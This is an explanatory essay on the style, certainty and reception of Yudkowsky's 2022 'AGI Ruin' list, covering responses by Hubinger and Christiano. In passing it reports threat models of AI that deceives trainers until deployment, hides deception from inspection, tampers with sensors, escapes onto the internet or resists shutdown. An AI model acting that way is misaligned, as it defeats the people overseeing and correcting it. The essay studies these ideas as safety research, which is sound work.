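# The tone, authority and epistemic style of Yudkowsky's "AGI Ruin: A List of Lethalities" (2022) and how readers reacted

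## What is the 2022 list and how did it come to be written?

*AGI Ruin: A List of Lethalities* is an essay that Eliezer Yudkowsky, an American writer on artificial intelligence, posted online on 5 June 2022. "AGI" stands for artificial general intelligence, an AI able to do the full range of human intellectual work or more. The essay has a short preamble and 43 numbered items. Most of the items are reasons why a sufficiently capable AI, built with anything like present methods, would kill everyone on Earth. The last few are about the people working on the problem and why Yudkowsky does not expect them to solve it. He hedges little and cites no literature, and readers have argued about his manner as well as his reasoning.

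In 2000 Yudkowsky co-founded what is now the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit that for most of its history did mathematical research on how to make such an AI safe. MIRI (2024) describes its mission as addressing the most serious hazards of smarter-than-human AI. In a January 2024 strategy update, it said it expected to prioritize policy work and public communication over research from then on. Yudkowsky and his MIRI colleague Nate Soares have since written a book for general readers, *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, whose title the computer scientist Scott Aaronson (2026) calls self-explanatory.

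The list appeared on LessWrong, a discussion site that Yudkowsky founded in 2009 for people who want to reason better and that has since become a main venue for debate about the dangers of AI. It also appeared on the EA Forum, the discussion site of effective altruism, a movement whose members try to work out how to do the most good with limited time and money. Many of them rank AI among the world's most pressing problems. Most written reactions to the list are on these two sites, so they come largely from people who already took the subject seriously.

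### The preamble and the basic ideas

Yudkowsky opens with three notes, numbered −3 to −1 so that they do not collide with the items proper.

In note −3, Yudkowsky assumes that readers already accept two ideas, orthogonality and instrumental convergence, and sends anyone who does not to a different introduction. Orthogonality is the thesis that a mind's capability and its goals are separate matters, so a very intelligent system could pursue almost any goal, including a pointless one. Instrumental convergence is the observation that very different goals call for the same intermediate steps. Whatever an AI wants, it will usually get more of it by acquiring resources and not letting anyone switch it off. In item 23, Yudkowsky makes this point with a stock phrase of the field, "you can't bring the coffee if you're dead". Together, the two ideas imply that an AI can be dangerous without hating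 people, if it has enough power and its goals leave them out.

This starting point made the list a poor first text for newcomers. Rob Bensinger of MIRI had been citing it to explain why he was worried, but found it long and more concerned with open technical problems than with "the basics". In 2023 he wrote *The basic reasons I expect AGI ruin* to cover them. In it, he uses "general intelligence" to mean whatever lets human brains do astrophysics, even though evolution never selected anyone for that skill.

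Note −2 explains what Yudkowsky means by "alignment". Researchers ordinarily use the word for getting an AI to act as its makers intend, but he sets a far lower bar. He would accept a powerful AGI that carried out some great feat of engineering with less than a fifty percent chance of killing more than a billion people, and he writes that "if there are any survivors, you solved alignment". He thinks nearly all the difficulty lies in avoiding near-certain extinction, and that reducing the risk from there to below five percent would take only slightly more work. The low bar preempts the complaint that he is demanding perfection. It also makes his thesis bolder, because he is claiming that current techniques can't meet even this standard.

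In the last note, Yudkowsky says he does not think alignment is impossible in principle. He guesses that with a textbook from a hundred years in the future, we could build a safe superintelligence in about six months. He draws an analogy to the history of neural networks, which pass signals through many layers of simple functions. For decades researchers mostly used the sigmoid, an S-shaped function that weakens the training signal as it travels through the layers. Its successor, the ReLU, returns its input if that is positive and zero otherwise. It is simpler and works much better, yet researchers took decades to find and adopt it. He thinks the methods that would make AGI safe may be just as simple and still be found too late.

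Yudkowsky thinks lateness is fatal because alignment has to work on the "first critical try", a requirement he introduces in item 3 and considers the source of practically all the danger. The first critical try is the first use of an AI capable enough that a failure of alignment would kill everyone, leaving no second attempt. Such an AI might be able to design working nanotechnology, or to break out onto the internet and build something smarter than itself on hacked machines. Engineers can still learn from failures with weaker AIs, but what they learn has to hold for a stronger system on which nobody can safely experiment.

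The remaining term, "pivotal act", comes from item 6 and means a single large action, done with a powerful AI, that stops anyone else from building an AI that destroys the world. Yudkowsky's usual example is burning all GPUs, the chips on which developers train AI systems. He says he does not advocate this, but uses it to indicate roughly how powerful an AI would have to be to carry out a pivotal act.

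### The three sections

In Section A (items 1 to 9), Yudkowsky argues that nobody can avoid the hard version of the problem. He says that AI will not stop at human ability, and that one far beyond it could kill everyone. Refusing to build it only delays the danger, he argues, because chips are everywhere and algorithms keep improving. He expects five more groups to be able to destroy the world within two years of the first. Building only a weak, harmless AI doesn't help, because someone else will build a strong one. He concludes that someone must perform a "pivotal act" that prevents this, and maintains that any AI weak enough to be safe for that reason would be too weak to perform one.

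Section B (items 10 to 36) is the technical core and contains well over half of the items. Yudkowsky argues that developers must train an AI where its mistakes are survivable and then rely on it where they are not, and he sees no reason to expect good behaviour to carry over. He also argues that training a system to score well on some measure does not give it the goal of scoring well on that measure. His evidence is that natural selection shaped humans to reproduce, yet they invented contraception. He adds that no one can yet read an AI's intentions from the billions of numbers inside it, and that training an AI against a detector of bad thoughts partly teaches it to have bad thoughts that are harder to detect. He ends the section by dismissing several proposed solutions, including having AIs check one another and keeping an AI confined.

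Section C (items 37 to 43) is about people rather than machines. Yudkowsky argues that most people working on AI safety choose problems on which they can appear to succeed, that more money would mainly produce more noise, and that no organisation has a plan that holds up to brief scrutiny. He also treats having had to write the list himself as evidence about the state of the field. He closes by comparing our world with imaginary ones that survive, where people started on the problem decades earlier and half the talent that went into string theory went into alignment instead.

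### How he came to write it

Yudkowsky says he tried several times to write an organised version and failed. People arrive with different ideas about why AGI would be survivable, and each wants their own idea answered first. Whatever order he chose, some of them were loudly upset. So he gave up and published what he calls "a poorly organized list of individual rants". He was not happy with it, but the alternative was to publish nothing. In item 41 he mentions that he had other things to do for the previous five years or so.

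Much of the list's material had already come up in online chats from September to November 2021, in which Yudkowsky and his MIRI colleagues debated researchers from other groups. According to *Late 2021 MIRI Conversations*, the participants included Paul Christiano of the Alignment Research Center, Richard Ngo, who later joined OpenAI, Rohin Shah of DeepMind, Ajeya Cotra of the funder Open Philanthropy and Carl Shulman of Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute. MIRI published the logs almost unedited so that outsiders could see the disagreements directly.

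Two of those disagreements recur in the list. Yudkowsky argued with Ngo about pivotal acts. Every such act that looked workable to him required a powerful process that searches through possible futures and picks those that score highest, which he considered very dangerous by default. He argued with Christiano about speed. Christiano expected developers to scale up existing systems such as GPT-3 over the coming decades, with effects that grew gradually and predictably. Yudkowsky thought that nobody yet knew how to build AGI, and that when someone found out, AGI would surprise the world and very quickly become powerful enough to save or destroy it. Item 15, on fast gains in capability, assumes something close to Yudkowsky's view.

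By early September 2021, Yudkowsky already thought the situation was "incredibly grim", according to MIRI's summary of a related discussion. He thought the field had made almost no progress, and he had no promising research idea of his own. In his view, success would require a "positive model violation", meaning that he would have to be wrong about something in a way that made the problem easier. He also called this a miracle, and both terms appear again in item 41 of the list.

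On 1 April 2022 he expressed even more pessimism in a LessWrong post called "MIRI announces new 'Death With Dignity' strategy". He wrote that humanity was not going to solve alignment or even try very hard. He argued that since survival was unattainable, people should aim to help the species "die with slightly more dignity".

Yudkowsky used the phrase to argue against resignation, although it suggests the opposite. He measures dignity by humanity's log odds of survival, or log(*p*/(1 − *p*)), where *p* is the probability of survival. With logarithms to base 2, raising that probability from 0.1 to 0.2 percent adds about one bit of dignity, as does raising it from 50 to 67 percent. Someone who thinks the odds are terrible can therefore still count a small improvement as a real achievement. Yudkowsky answered "Don't be ridiculous" when an imaginary reader asked whether dignity meant accepting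 death and giving up the fight.

The date caused much of the confusion. At the end of the post, the imaginary reader asks whether it is an April Fools' joke. Yudkowsky replies "Why, of course!" and calls it a preview of what he might need to say if matters ever became that desperate. When the reader asks which version to believe, he tells them to work out what is true. He had explained just before that people who might panic should have an easy line of retreat, so the joke seems to have been a way out for anyone who wanted one. It left others unsure how seriously to take the post. One LessWrong user, insisting on being completely serious, asked how people there could help with the new strategy.

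Someone at MIRI then clarified, with Yudkowsky's and Soares's endorsement, that only the title and that last answer were in jest and that the rest of the post stated Yudkowsky's views honestly. According to the clarification, MIRI's research leadership did, on balance, rate the chance of success as very low, but MIRI had not given up on reducing the risk and did not require its researchers to share either the pessimism or the slogan. *Don't die with dignity; instead play to your outs*, a reply on LessWrong, granted for the sake of argument that the outlook was that bad and that maximising the log odds was the right aim, but objected that the framing sounded depressing and likely to sap motivation.

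In the exchange over the clarification, a reader complained that Yudkowsky kept announcing extreme pessimism without explaining his reasons or what had changed. MIRI replied by pointing to the published chat logs, which were very long, and conceded that a post collecting the main points was overdue. Yudkowsky posted the list nine weeks after the April announcement. It put his reasons on a single page, though it was not the strategy document MIRI had in mind. He kept the April vocabulary, writing in the preamble that publishing the list seemed "marginally more dignified" than publishing nothing.

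### How much attention it drew

LessWrong users vote posts up or down, which gives each post a score. In the second half of 2024 the list had 905 points, the highest score on the site, and 701 comments. Christiano's reply, "Where I agree and disagree with Eliezer", posted two weeks after the list, was second with 887 points. By February 2026 the copy of Yudkowsky's post on the Alignment Forum, a companion site for technical work, showed 713 comments, so nearly all of the discussion under the post took place in its first two years.

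A second measure is LessWrong's annual review, in which users look back at a year's posts at least a year later. The review is partly meant to signal which posts were most important, according to *Vote in the LessWrong Review*, and the site then compiles the leading ones. Users published 5,330 posts in 2022, of which 168 reached the final vote in January 2024. *Voting Results for the 2022 Review* shows that the 333 voters ranked the list first, "Death With Dignity" second and Christiano's reply third.

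That ranking measures importance, not agreement. Voters could mark a post as good, important or extremely important, with weights of 1, 4 and 9, and could also vote against it. Christiano's reply, much of which sets out disagreements, also ranked high, which suggests that many voters valued the dispute as well as the list. The voters were a few hundred users of a site that Yudkowsky founded, so the result is weak evidence of his standing among AI researchers at large.

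Other writers have kept returning to the list. Beneath one copy of *AGI Ruin* are links to well over a hundred later posts and comments, the most recent from August 2026. They include a response from DeepMind's alignment team, two months after publication, and several attempts to restate or refute the whole argument. In April 2026, the post *Reevaluating AGI Ruin in 2026* reviewed the items in light of four more years of AI progress, and its commenters soon disagreed about what Yudkowsky had meant by items 4, 12 and 19.

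## How does the list state its claims?

Yudkowsky writes most of the items as plain statements of fact. He introduces them in *AGI Ruin* as "some different true things that could be said, to contradict various false things" that people believe about surviving AGI. He makes the main point of many items in a short, unqualified sentence, such as "There's no plan" (item 42) or "the AI does not think like you do" (item 33).

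That second sentence is about machines that nobody had built. In the comments under Yudkowsky's post, the alignment researcher Koen Holtman objected that many of the "true things" are "purely speculative claims about the probable nature of future AGI technology", and that several rest on little more than an informed gut feeling. The objection applies to much of Section B, but less to item 25, where Yudkowsky describes the state of research in 2022 by writing that nobody knows what is going on inside the "giant inscrutable matrices" of a neural network. He uses the same grammar for reports and forecasts, so readers have to work out which is which.

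Only item 2 describes at any length how an AI might kill people, although some readers expected a list of such methods from the title. In this scenario, an AI gets onto the internet, emails DNA sequences to a firm that turns them into proteins, and persuades someone to mix the proteins in a beaker. The proteins form a tiny factory, which builds "diamondoid bacteria" that spread through the atmosphere, enter human bloodstreams and strike everyone at the same moment. Yudkowsky calls this a lower bound, meaning a capable enough AI could do at least this much and might well find something better. One commenter thought it was a poor example because nuclear arsenals or engineered pathogens would make the same point without requiring readers to believe in nanotechnology.

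### Voices and sarcasm

Section A opens with its thesis, while Sections B and C each open with an imaginary reader who has missed the point. Section B's reader thinks machine learning is "like a genie where you just give it a wish, right?" and would train a large network on examples of nice behaviour and "throw in the word 'corrigibility' somewhere" (corrigibility is an AI's willingness to let people correct it or shut it down). Section C's reader is reassured that the major organisations are expressing "Very Grave Concern".

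These speakers hold about the weakest form of the optimistic view. Later items address better objections, but in item 15 Yudkowsky responds to one by describing the sort of person who would raise it. Having just argued from human evolution, he expects some readers to "rationalize reasons" why the comparison does not apply to AI training. He quotes one such reason, that training has less of an information bottleneck than evolution, and says these readers will label their inside view an outside view. He does not address the bottleneck itself. A commenter replied that any solution to alignment will exploit some difference between AI and evolved humans, so the human example alone is not enough to distinguish good proposals from bad ones.

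The sarcasm is frequent and often funny. In item 5, *AGI Ruin* recommends a sponge to anyone who only wants an object that does nothing dangerous. In item 2, Yudkowsky recalls critics who doubted that even a superintelligence could work out how proteins fold, and says he hears this less often "for some odd reason" since AlphaFold 2, DeepMind's protein-folding program. He names Facebook AI Research six times, five of them as the laboratory that destroys the world a few months or years after somebody else has been careful.

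The prose between the jokes is dense with technical terms. One commenter who had read all of LessWrong's standard introductory text called the reading level "stunningly high" and could barely follow some passages.

In Section C Yudkowsky starts writing about himself in the third person. He writes that no candidate plan survives "Eliezer instantly pointing at the giant visible gaping holes", and that organisations do not realise they need a plan "without Eliezer yelling at them". In item 43 he is "one tired guy with health problems". The third person lets him treat his own position as a fact that an outside observer would count as a bad sign. It also makes the most personal items the hardest to answer without talking about him.

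### References

No item cites a paper by title or author. Yudkowsky's evidence consists of analogies, thought experiments and well-known cases such as AlphaZero, DeepMind's program that taught itself Go. The only outside document he quotes is the proposal for the 1956 Dartmouth workshop, which aimed to make a significant advance on machine intelligence in a single summer. Item 23 links to an account of MIRI's failed attempt to design an agent that would let itself be shut down.

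Elsewhere he mentions support for a claim without giving it. In item 2 he says there has been "pretty detailed analysis" of what nanotechnology could do, but doesn't say who did it. In item 16 he says there seem to be "deep theoretical reasons" why training an AI on a goal will not give it that goal, but doesn't state them there. Some of the later items in Section B may be those reasons, but he doesn't say so.

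### How certain he says he is

In note −2 of the preamble, Yudkowsky puts the chance that an AGI built with present techniques kills everyone at "roughly 1". In note −1, he grants that alignment is possible in principle. The two notes are compatible because the estimate assumes that people build the AGI with the methods and time they have, and get no second attempt.

The condition is broad, covering anything that resembles the current pathway "or any other pathway we can easily jump to". Yudkowsky does not say what would count as easy, and he gives no date for AGI.

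He also leaves open how the items combine. One commenter read them as some forty statements that must all be true for humanity to be doomed, and thought that statistically unlikely. On that reading, if 42 independent claims were each 95 percent likely, the chance that all of them were true would be only about 12 percent. But Yudkowsky says he is contradicting different false beliefs held by different people, which suggests that each item rules out one way of avoiding doom. He writes that item 16 is "sufficient on its own" to rule out whole categories of proposals. If the items do work separately, a mistake in one would make only the way it ruled out possible again.

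The second reading is closer to the text, though it does not fit every item. If item 4 is wrong and the world can choose not to build AGI, much of Section B becomes less urgent. Yudkowsky marks a few items as especially important, including item 3, on the first critical try, and item 21, where he calls one sentence "the central result", but he does not lay out which items depend on which.

### The hedges

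Bensinger, who agrees with him about alignment, described Yudkowsky in the comments as speaking "more bluntly and with less hedging than I normally would". "Less hedging" is accurate, and "no hedging" would not be. These are the main qualifiers in *AGI Ruin*:

| Item | Yudkowsky's words | What he is qualifying |
|---|---|---|
| 12 | "may fail to show up" | whether dangerous problems are visible in weaker AIs |
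| 13 | "if, being otherwise ignorant, we guess" | an estimate that half of the problems appear only after AIs start to deceive |
| 15 | "seem likely" | fast gains in capability |
| 24 | "looks unworkable" | building an AI that accepts correction |
| 32 | "hard and probably impossible" | training a powerful AI purely by imitating human words |
| 33 | "very likely, incredibly alien" | what goes on inside GPT-3 |
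| 35 | "can probably behave as a single agent" | groups of very intelligent AIs |
| 38 | "does not appear to me" | whether the field of AI safety is productive |
| 41 | "It's guaranteed that some of my analysis is mistaken" | the whole list |

Most of the list's hedges concern how or when a problem will appear, or the state of the field, and very few qualify its conclusion. Some apparent hedges are jokes. In item 13, for example, Yudkowsky sets out everything researchers would have to foresee and reproduce in the laboratory, then ends by saying that it "sounds possibly kinda hard".

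Yudkowsky makes his broadest admission of error in item 41, and immediately qualifies it by adding that the mistakes are "not necessarily in a hopeful direction". That is reasonable about any single item, but less so about the overall estimate, because a probability of roughly 1 can hardly rise. If there is a 10 percent chance that the analysis is badly wrong, and the risk of extinction in that case is 50 percent, the overall risk is about 95 percent, which is still appalling but no longer nearly certain. Yudkowsky could answer, though he does not do so here, that no likely mistake would lower the risk that far, since so many other items would still stand.

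### Item 7, taken apart

Item 7 of *AGI Ruin* ends with one of the list's least qualified claims: "There are no pivotal weak acts." A pivotal weak act would stop every other AGI from destroying the world a year later. An AI could do it while still "passively safe" (too weak to be dangerous even if its goals were wrong), and people could not already do it without the AI. The last condition rules out suggestions such as bombing the most advanced chip factories, which, as one commenter pointed out, the US government could already do.

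Yudkowsky argues that keeping every other AGI from being built takes a great deal of power, and that weakness can't be what makes something that powerful safe. He supports the first claim by observing that the other developers do not want to be stopped and are roughly as capable as you are, so to beat them you would need an AI that can work out things you could not.

His evidence is weaker. He says that nobody in the community has successfully named such an act, and adds in item 11 that this is "not for want of people looking", but he doesn't say who looked or what they proposed. The only candidate he discusses in item 7, having GPT-4 argue for scientific literacy on Twitter, is easy to dismiss. He also says in item 6 that all known pivotal acts lie outside the Overton window, the range of ideas that people can respectably discuss, so someone with a candidate might have kept quiet about it.

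The item also depends on premises that he does not state in it. One is that a single decisive act is necessary and many smaller measures could not replace it. Another is that governments and agreements cannot hold the other developers back, which he argues in item 4. A third is that people cannot safely check a plan they could not have devised, which he argues in item 30.

Commenters challenged these premises. One proposed that an AI could help the leading powers coordinate an emergency response. Yudkowsky replied that he could coordinate them himself if they were willing, and that if the solution was mind control, the AI would not be weak. Another suggested safety research, regulatory bodies and monitoring systems. A third argued that checking a plan is easier than inventing one, and Yudkowsky told him in capitals to name the actual act.

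Someone then tried, proposing that the AI design software tools for molecular-scale engineering. People would test the tools piece by piece and do the designing themselves. Yudkowsky answered that he had needed more than five seconds to think about it, "so that's already a huge victory", and restated the proposal to check that he had understood it. His reply was more open than the wording of item 7 suggests.

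A writer with the same view but a more cautious style might have put the item like this:

> I know of no task that would keep every other developer from destroying the world a year later and that an AI could do while still too weak to be dangerous. I am about 90 percent confident that none exists. My main reason is the simple argument that stopping all the others takes more ability than they have, and an AI with that much ability is no longer too weak to be dangerous. I have not surveyed the proposals systematically, but I have discussed several with colleagues, some of them in MIRI's published conversations of 2021, and each seemed either too weak or too dangerous. I am assuming that the leading developer has about a year, that regulation will not hold the others back, and that people cannot reliably check a plan they could not have devised. I would change my mind if I saw a specific proposal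 that was both safe and sufficient, or good evidence that governments can enforce a halt.

The 90 percent and the description of the search are placeholders, because Yudkowsky gives neither. The paragraph has the same argument as his and is shorter, but it adds the basis for the claim, its assumptions and the evidence that would count against it.

### The written norms

Yudkowsky's readers were used to being told how confident a writer was and why. In "Reasoning Transparency", Muehlhauser (2017) described what Open Philanthropy wanted from written analysis. He starts from the reader's question, "How should I update my view in response to this?" To help readers answer it, he says, writers should open with a summary that links to the details, indicate which considerations matter most, and say how confident they are in each major claim and what support they have for it.

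Muehlhauser's standard does not require formal citations. He describes a review of a malaria charity with 125 endnotes as an extreme case, probably not worth the effort for most analysts. His list of acceptable kinds of support includes "a general intuition you have about how the world works" and a source the writer can no longer remember. In one of his own examples, he gives cost estimates that he says come from vague memories of conversations. Yudkowsky could therefore have met the standard without footnotes by labelling his intuitions as intuitions, but he only partly meets the second recommendation and hardly meets the other two.

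LessWrong has a lighter custom, the "epistemic status" line at the top of a post. In *Epistemic State*, muflax introduced an early version to keep old texts online without readers assuming that their author still believed them. According to a definition quoted in *Epistemic status*, an EA Forum explainer, authors use the line to tell readers how confident they are, how much reputation they will stake on the post and what tests its thesis has passed.

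*Epistemic Effort*, a LessWrong post, proposed that authors state what they had done to check an idea, from thinking about it for five minutes to running a randomised trial. Yudkowsky's list includes no such statement. One commenter on the post recalled that intelligence analysts had meant very different probabilities by words like "likely", and Yudkowsky's "probably" has the same problem. In the preamble he calls the items "rants", but he is apologising for their organisation, not expressing doubt about their content.

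Because the labels are missing, a reader of *AGI Ruin* cannot tell how thoroughly anyone searched for pivotal weak acts, or whether Yudkowsky is surer of item 7 than of item 35. Readers can check the claims he states exactly. In item 1 he writes that each bit of new information can eliminate "at most half the probability mass of all hypotheses under consideration". A commenter pointed out that this is true only on average.

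Suppose every hypothesis predicts the next bit with certainty, and those predicting a 1 have a combined probability of *p*. A 1 then eliminates 1 − *p* of the total probability and a 0 eliminates *p*, so the expected amount eliminated is 2*p*(1 − *p*), which never exceeds one half. But if *p* is 0.01, a 1 eliminates 99 percent. As the commenter said, the error does not harm the argument, and a vaguer sentence would have hidden it.

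A carefully labelled claim may still come without an argument to examine. One of Muehlhauser's model sentences states that, on Open Philanthropy's understanding, it is "not clearly possible" to build an advanced AI agent that avoids all challenges of a certain kind. A footnote explains that the reasoning "cannot be easily summarized" and comes from reading and many informal conversations. This honestly tells readers how much weight to put on the judgement, but gives them no step in the reasoning to dispute. Item 7 of Yudkowsky's list does include such steps, and commenters began proposing counterexamples under the post.

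## Could nobody else have written it?

The highest-rated comment under the list was about Yudkowsky's suggestion, in items 39 and 41, that nobody else could have written it, and had little to do with whether AI would kill everyone. He offers this as another reason for pessimism, because if only one person can see the difficulties, and that person is tired and in poor health, the world is badly placed to solve them.

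### What Yudkowsky claims

In item 39 of *AGI Ruin*, Yudkowsky writes that he worked all this out "using the null string as input". A null string is text with no characters, so he means that nobody had to argue him into his conclusions. He finds it hard to feel hopeful about people who saw the problem only after someone else persuaded them. He calls the ability to notice lethal difficulties unaided "an opaque piece of cognitive machinery" and does not know how to teach it. He guesses that it is related to "security mindset", the habit of assuming that a system will fail and looking for how.

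In item 41 he turns this into a standard for core alignment researchers. Reading the list and agreeing with it isn't enough, he writes. To be "a peer of its author", someone must be able to write it from scratch without prompting, which he says is the same ability needed to notice and fix its flaws. He says that apparently nobody wrote such a document before he did, even though he had been busy with other things for about five years. He concludes that, twenty-one years after he started, humanity "still has only one gamepiece that can do that".

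Nobody else had published such a list by June 2022, and Yudkowsky's critics accepted that. He infers that nobody else could have. He considers one other explanation, that somebody knew everything in the list but could not write well enough to attempt it, and says he is not particularly hopeful that this is true. He doesn't discuss the possibility that able people thought the list was not worth writing, or disagreed with its conclusion.

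The standard is also strange for a research field. One LessWrong user compared it to telling people they can't make progress on climate change unless they discovered the problem themselves. But at least one reader took it seriously, and said they had stopped reading other people's views on alignment in order to develop their own.

Yudkowsky soon softened item 39, after a commenter pointed out that the "null string" didn't fit his essays about how his views had developed. He changed the phrase to a "nearly empty string of uncommon social inputs" and said that he had received all sorts of empirical inputs. He also thought it fair to count the roboticist Hans Moravec, the nanotechnology theorist Eric Drexler and the science-fiction writer Vernor Vinge, among others, as having told him that the subject was important. On this account, others pointed him to the topic and he then worked out the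 difficulties himself. That is still unusual, but it means he differs from the researchers he criticises only in degree.

### Hubinger's comparison with earlier work

Evan Hubinger, an alignment researcher who then worked at MIRI, wrote the top-rated comment. He called it "ridiculously unfair" to complain that somebody else should have written the list already. He argued that anyone who writes an overview of AI safety has to choose from many possible points, so different authors will always produce different lists. Many of Yudkowsky's items also respond to particular bad plans, and there are far too many bad plans for anyone to have answered them all in advance. This is a good reply to the demand that someone should have written the same list, but a weaker reply to Yudkowsky's complaint, because a different list of similar quality would presumably have satisfied him.

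Hubinger was confident that he, Paul Christiano, Richard Ngo or Scott Garrabrant of MIRI had already written about every core technical idea in the list. He went through items 1 to 36, leaving out the items about people in Section C, and named an earlier text for 34 of them. He set aside the other two, items 11 and 34, as replies to specific bad plans.

Hubinger relied most on *Risks from Learned Optimization in Advanced Machine Learning Systems*, a 2019 paper he wrote with colleagues, which he cited for all or part of ten items. It is about the possibility that training will produce a system that itself searches for ways to achieve some goal, and that this goal will differ from the one its developers intended. Hubinger and his co-authors called such a system a mesa-optimizer, and warned that it might behave well during training just so that its developers would not modify it. He also cited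 Ngo's *AGI safety from first principles* for items 1, 2, 4 and 15, and a report from Christiano's Alignment Research Center (ARC) for items 18 and 20.

To test his matches, Hubinger drew three random numbers between 1 and 36 and got 32, 34 and 15. Since he had set item 34 aside, he drew a replacement and got 14. He then quoted the earlier passages beside Yudkowsky's.

Yudkowsky writes in item 14 that some problems may not appear until an AI is already dangerous, and gives the example of an AI that has a real option of killing and replacing its programmers. This is a good match for an earlier discussion by Hubinger and his co-authors of how a deceptive AI might tell training from deployment. One clue they listed was whether the AI had a good opportunity to defect against its programmers.

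Item 15 is only a partial match. In it, Yudkowsky claims that AI capability may rise fast, and that a fast rise may break many of the conditions that alignment depended on, all at once. Hubinger quoted Ngo's argument for only the first claim. Ngo pointed out that game-playing programs such as AlphaGo had quickly gone from top amateur to superhuman play, and asked whether each improvement in an AI's intelligence would let it build a successor that improved by even more. A commenter noted that the quotation doesn't explain why this makes alignment harder, but did not press the point.

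The same commenter thought Hubinger "quite off the mark" on item 32, where Yudkowsky argues that words reveal only the surface of human thought. He concludes that an AI that imitated human writing well enough to be powerful would need its own machinery for working out what people would say, and that this machinery would be dangerous. Hubinger quoted a passage of his own saying that imitating human language would probably be a competitive way to train AI for highly cognitive tasks, but probably not for fine motor control. He had published on the same question but had not made Yudkowsky's argument, and his tentative answer leaned the other way.

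So the spot check gave one good match, one partial match and one probable miss. Three draws are too few to say much about the other items. If a fifth of Hubinger's matches were wrong, three random draws would still all look fine about half the time (0.8³ ≈ 0.51). The full set of citations is better evidence. It shows that most of the topics were in print, but a reader would have to compare each pair of texts to know how many of the arguments were.

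### What was missing from the literature, and from the list

Several commenters accepted that most of the list's material had already been published, but still valued the list. One said its main value was having everything in one short place. Another thought Yudkowsky had explained more clearly and frankly than the cited texts why humanity was on course for disaster. A specialist would have had to search at least a dozen texts to assemble the same material, and a newcomer would not have known where to start.

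One of these commenters took Yudkowsky to be asking why nobody else seemed to be discovering new difficulties to add, a complaint that Hubinger's citations do not address. The commenter admired *Risks from Learned Optimization* but remembered it as "prompted". He imagined that Yudkowsky had read it as a presentable version of "demons", an older name for the same kind of unwanted optimizer, and had learned nothing from it.

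Yudkowsky then invited Hubinger to name some foreseeable difficulties that the list had left out, with "bonus points" for any that Yudkowsky had not invented. He added that most people may not realise how much of the field is "myself wearing various trenchcoats", meaning that many ideas credited to others were originally his. Hubinger said this was easy enough and gave five, off the top of his head:

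- Some things are easier to recognise than to produce. A deceptive AI could wait for a signal that its trainers are unable to fake, so testing it on hostile examples can never guarantee that it is honest.
- Nobody can verify that a model is safe by inspecting the finished model alone, even with perfect tools. It might have influenced its own training so as to hide its deception in encrypted form.
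- No tool can check in general how a model will behave. Hubinger cited Rice's theorem, a result in computer science which implies that no single procedure can decide such questions for every program. Researchers might still be able to check for some internal feature that guarantees the behaviour they want.
- A preference that developers build into training may not carry over when the model runs a search of its own. For example, the fastest way to search for algorithms is not to search for the fastest algorithm.
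- A model that cares only about its immediate task may still deceive people, for instance if it cooperates with other copies of itself.

Yudkowsky urged Hubinger to turn this into a post and keep going for as long as he could. Yudkowsky added that he had, to a noticeable extent, been trying to list difficulties more central than these. A third commenter replied that people probably disagree about which difficulties are central, which was part of Hubinger's original point.

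Hubinger produced five such problems on request, which weakens the claim that nobody else could notice them. His answer doesn't meet the standard in item 41, because Yudkowsky had prompted him. The exchange also moved the dispute from whether other people could find difficulties to whether they could find the important ones, and no one had proposed a way of judging importance that both sides would accept.

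### Christiano's answer

Christiano (2022) answered item 41 in *Where I agree and disagree with Eliezer*. He thought the list was "mostly aimed at rhetoric or pedagogy", and saw no reason to expect other researchers to have made writing one a priority. In his view, its main contribution was to collect points people had already made and rant about them, so it mostly reflected on Yudkowsky as a writer. He also thought Yudkowsky's choice of important ideas owed more to his idiosyncratic interests than to any objective fact about the problem.

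Similarly, one reader commented under the list that they had learned little from it compared with what they already knew. If specialists had little to learn from such a document, they had little reason to write one for each other, though they might still have written one for newcomers, as MIRI had conceded it should.

Christiano also argued that researchers were making more careful arguments about more important difficulties elsewhere. His example was ARC's report on Eliciting Latent Knowledge (ELK), the problem of getting an AI to report honestly what it knows, even when people can't check the answer. He said the report described at least ten difficulties "of the same type and severity" as the twenty or so technical ones in Yudkowsky's list. He estimated that about half of the ten overlapped with the list, and he considered the other half, if anything, more important because they applied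 to approaches that researchers might realistically use.

He listed the ten in a footnote, and several describe ways honest reporting could fail. An AI whose goal depends on sensor readings can tamper with the sensors, perhaps in ways people would not recognise however long they looked. If developers train an AI to give answers that human judges approve of, it will eventually learn to reproduce the judges' mistakes. Even if the judges make no mistakes in training, the AI may learn to predict what a person would say rather than say what is true. The two give the same answers except on questions that people would get wrong.

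Christiano's last example of a comparable difficulty is close to the fourth of Hubinger's missing points. If developers reward an AI for answering quickly, its best strategy may be to search internally for a slow method of answering, because a slow method can be quicker to find. Christiano and Hubinger had read each other's work, so they didn't discover this problem independently, but the overlap suggests that specialists shared knowledge of such problems beyond those on Yudkowsky's list.

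The comparison with ELK is limited evidence. Christiano founded ARC, so he was judging his own organisation's report, and he estimated the overlap without matching the ten difficulties to numbered items. The report also covers one research problem in depth, whereas Yudkowsky covers topics from chip supply to researchers' motives. Still, Christiano and his colleagues published the report before Yudkowsky's list, and nobody had asked them to compete with him.

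Christiano agreed that relatively few researchers were working effectively on the technical problems most relevant to extinction. But he thought Yudkowsky had not engaged with the most serious hopes for solving alignment, and that this mattered if Yudkowsky wanted to complain about other people failing to produce similar lists.

### The corrigibility challenge

Readers had asked Yudkowsky why he hadn't challenged them to write such a list if he wanted to show that nobody else could. He challenged them on 19 June 2022, about two hours after Christiano's post, in *Let's See You Write That Corrigibility Tag*.

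The subject was corrigibility. Yudkowsky uses the word for any property that would keep an AI from wanting to kill its makers if they had not built it exactly right, not only a willingness to be corrected or shut down. Two such properties are low impact, which means changing as little of the world as possible, and myopia, which means caring only about the near future.

He was writing a list of such principles for a collaborative online novel, in which authors take turns and each turn is called a "tag". His characters needed rules for building an AI that could do one limited task without destroying the world. He had given himself an afternoon, and the draft was 2,169 words long. He planned to publish it in a day or so and invited readers to do better before then.

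Yudkowsky wrote that such tests persuade nobody and that he did not really believe in them, because he could not pass many tests that other people had built around something they found easy. This is a fair reason not to read much into other people's failures. He also said that, so far as he knew, he had invented every such principle except myopia and quantilization, a method by Jessica Taylor in which an AI picks at random from among its better options instead of always taking the best. But he gave little weight to having been first, since ideas like low impact had always seemed to him easy to propose and harder to solve. If they are easy to propose, a list of them is weak evidence that its author has a rare ability.

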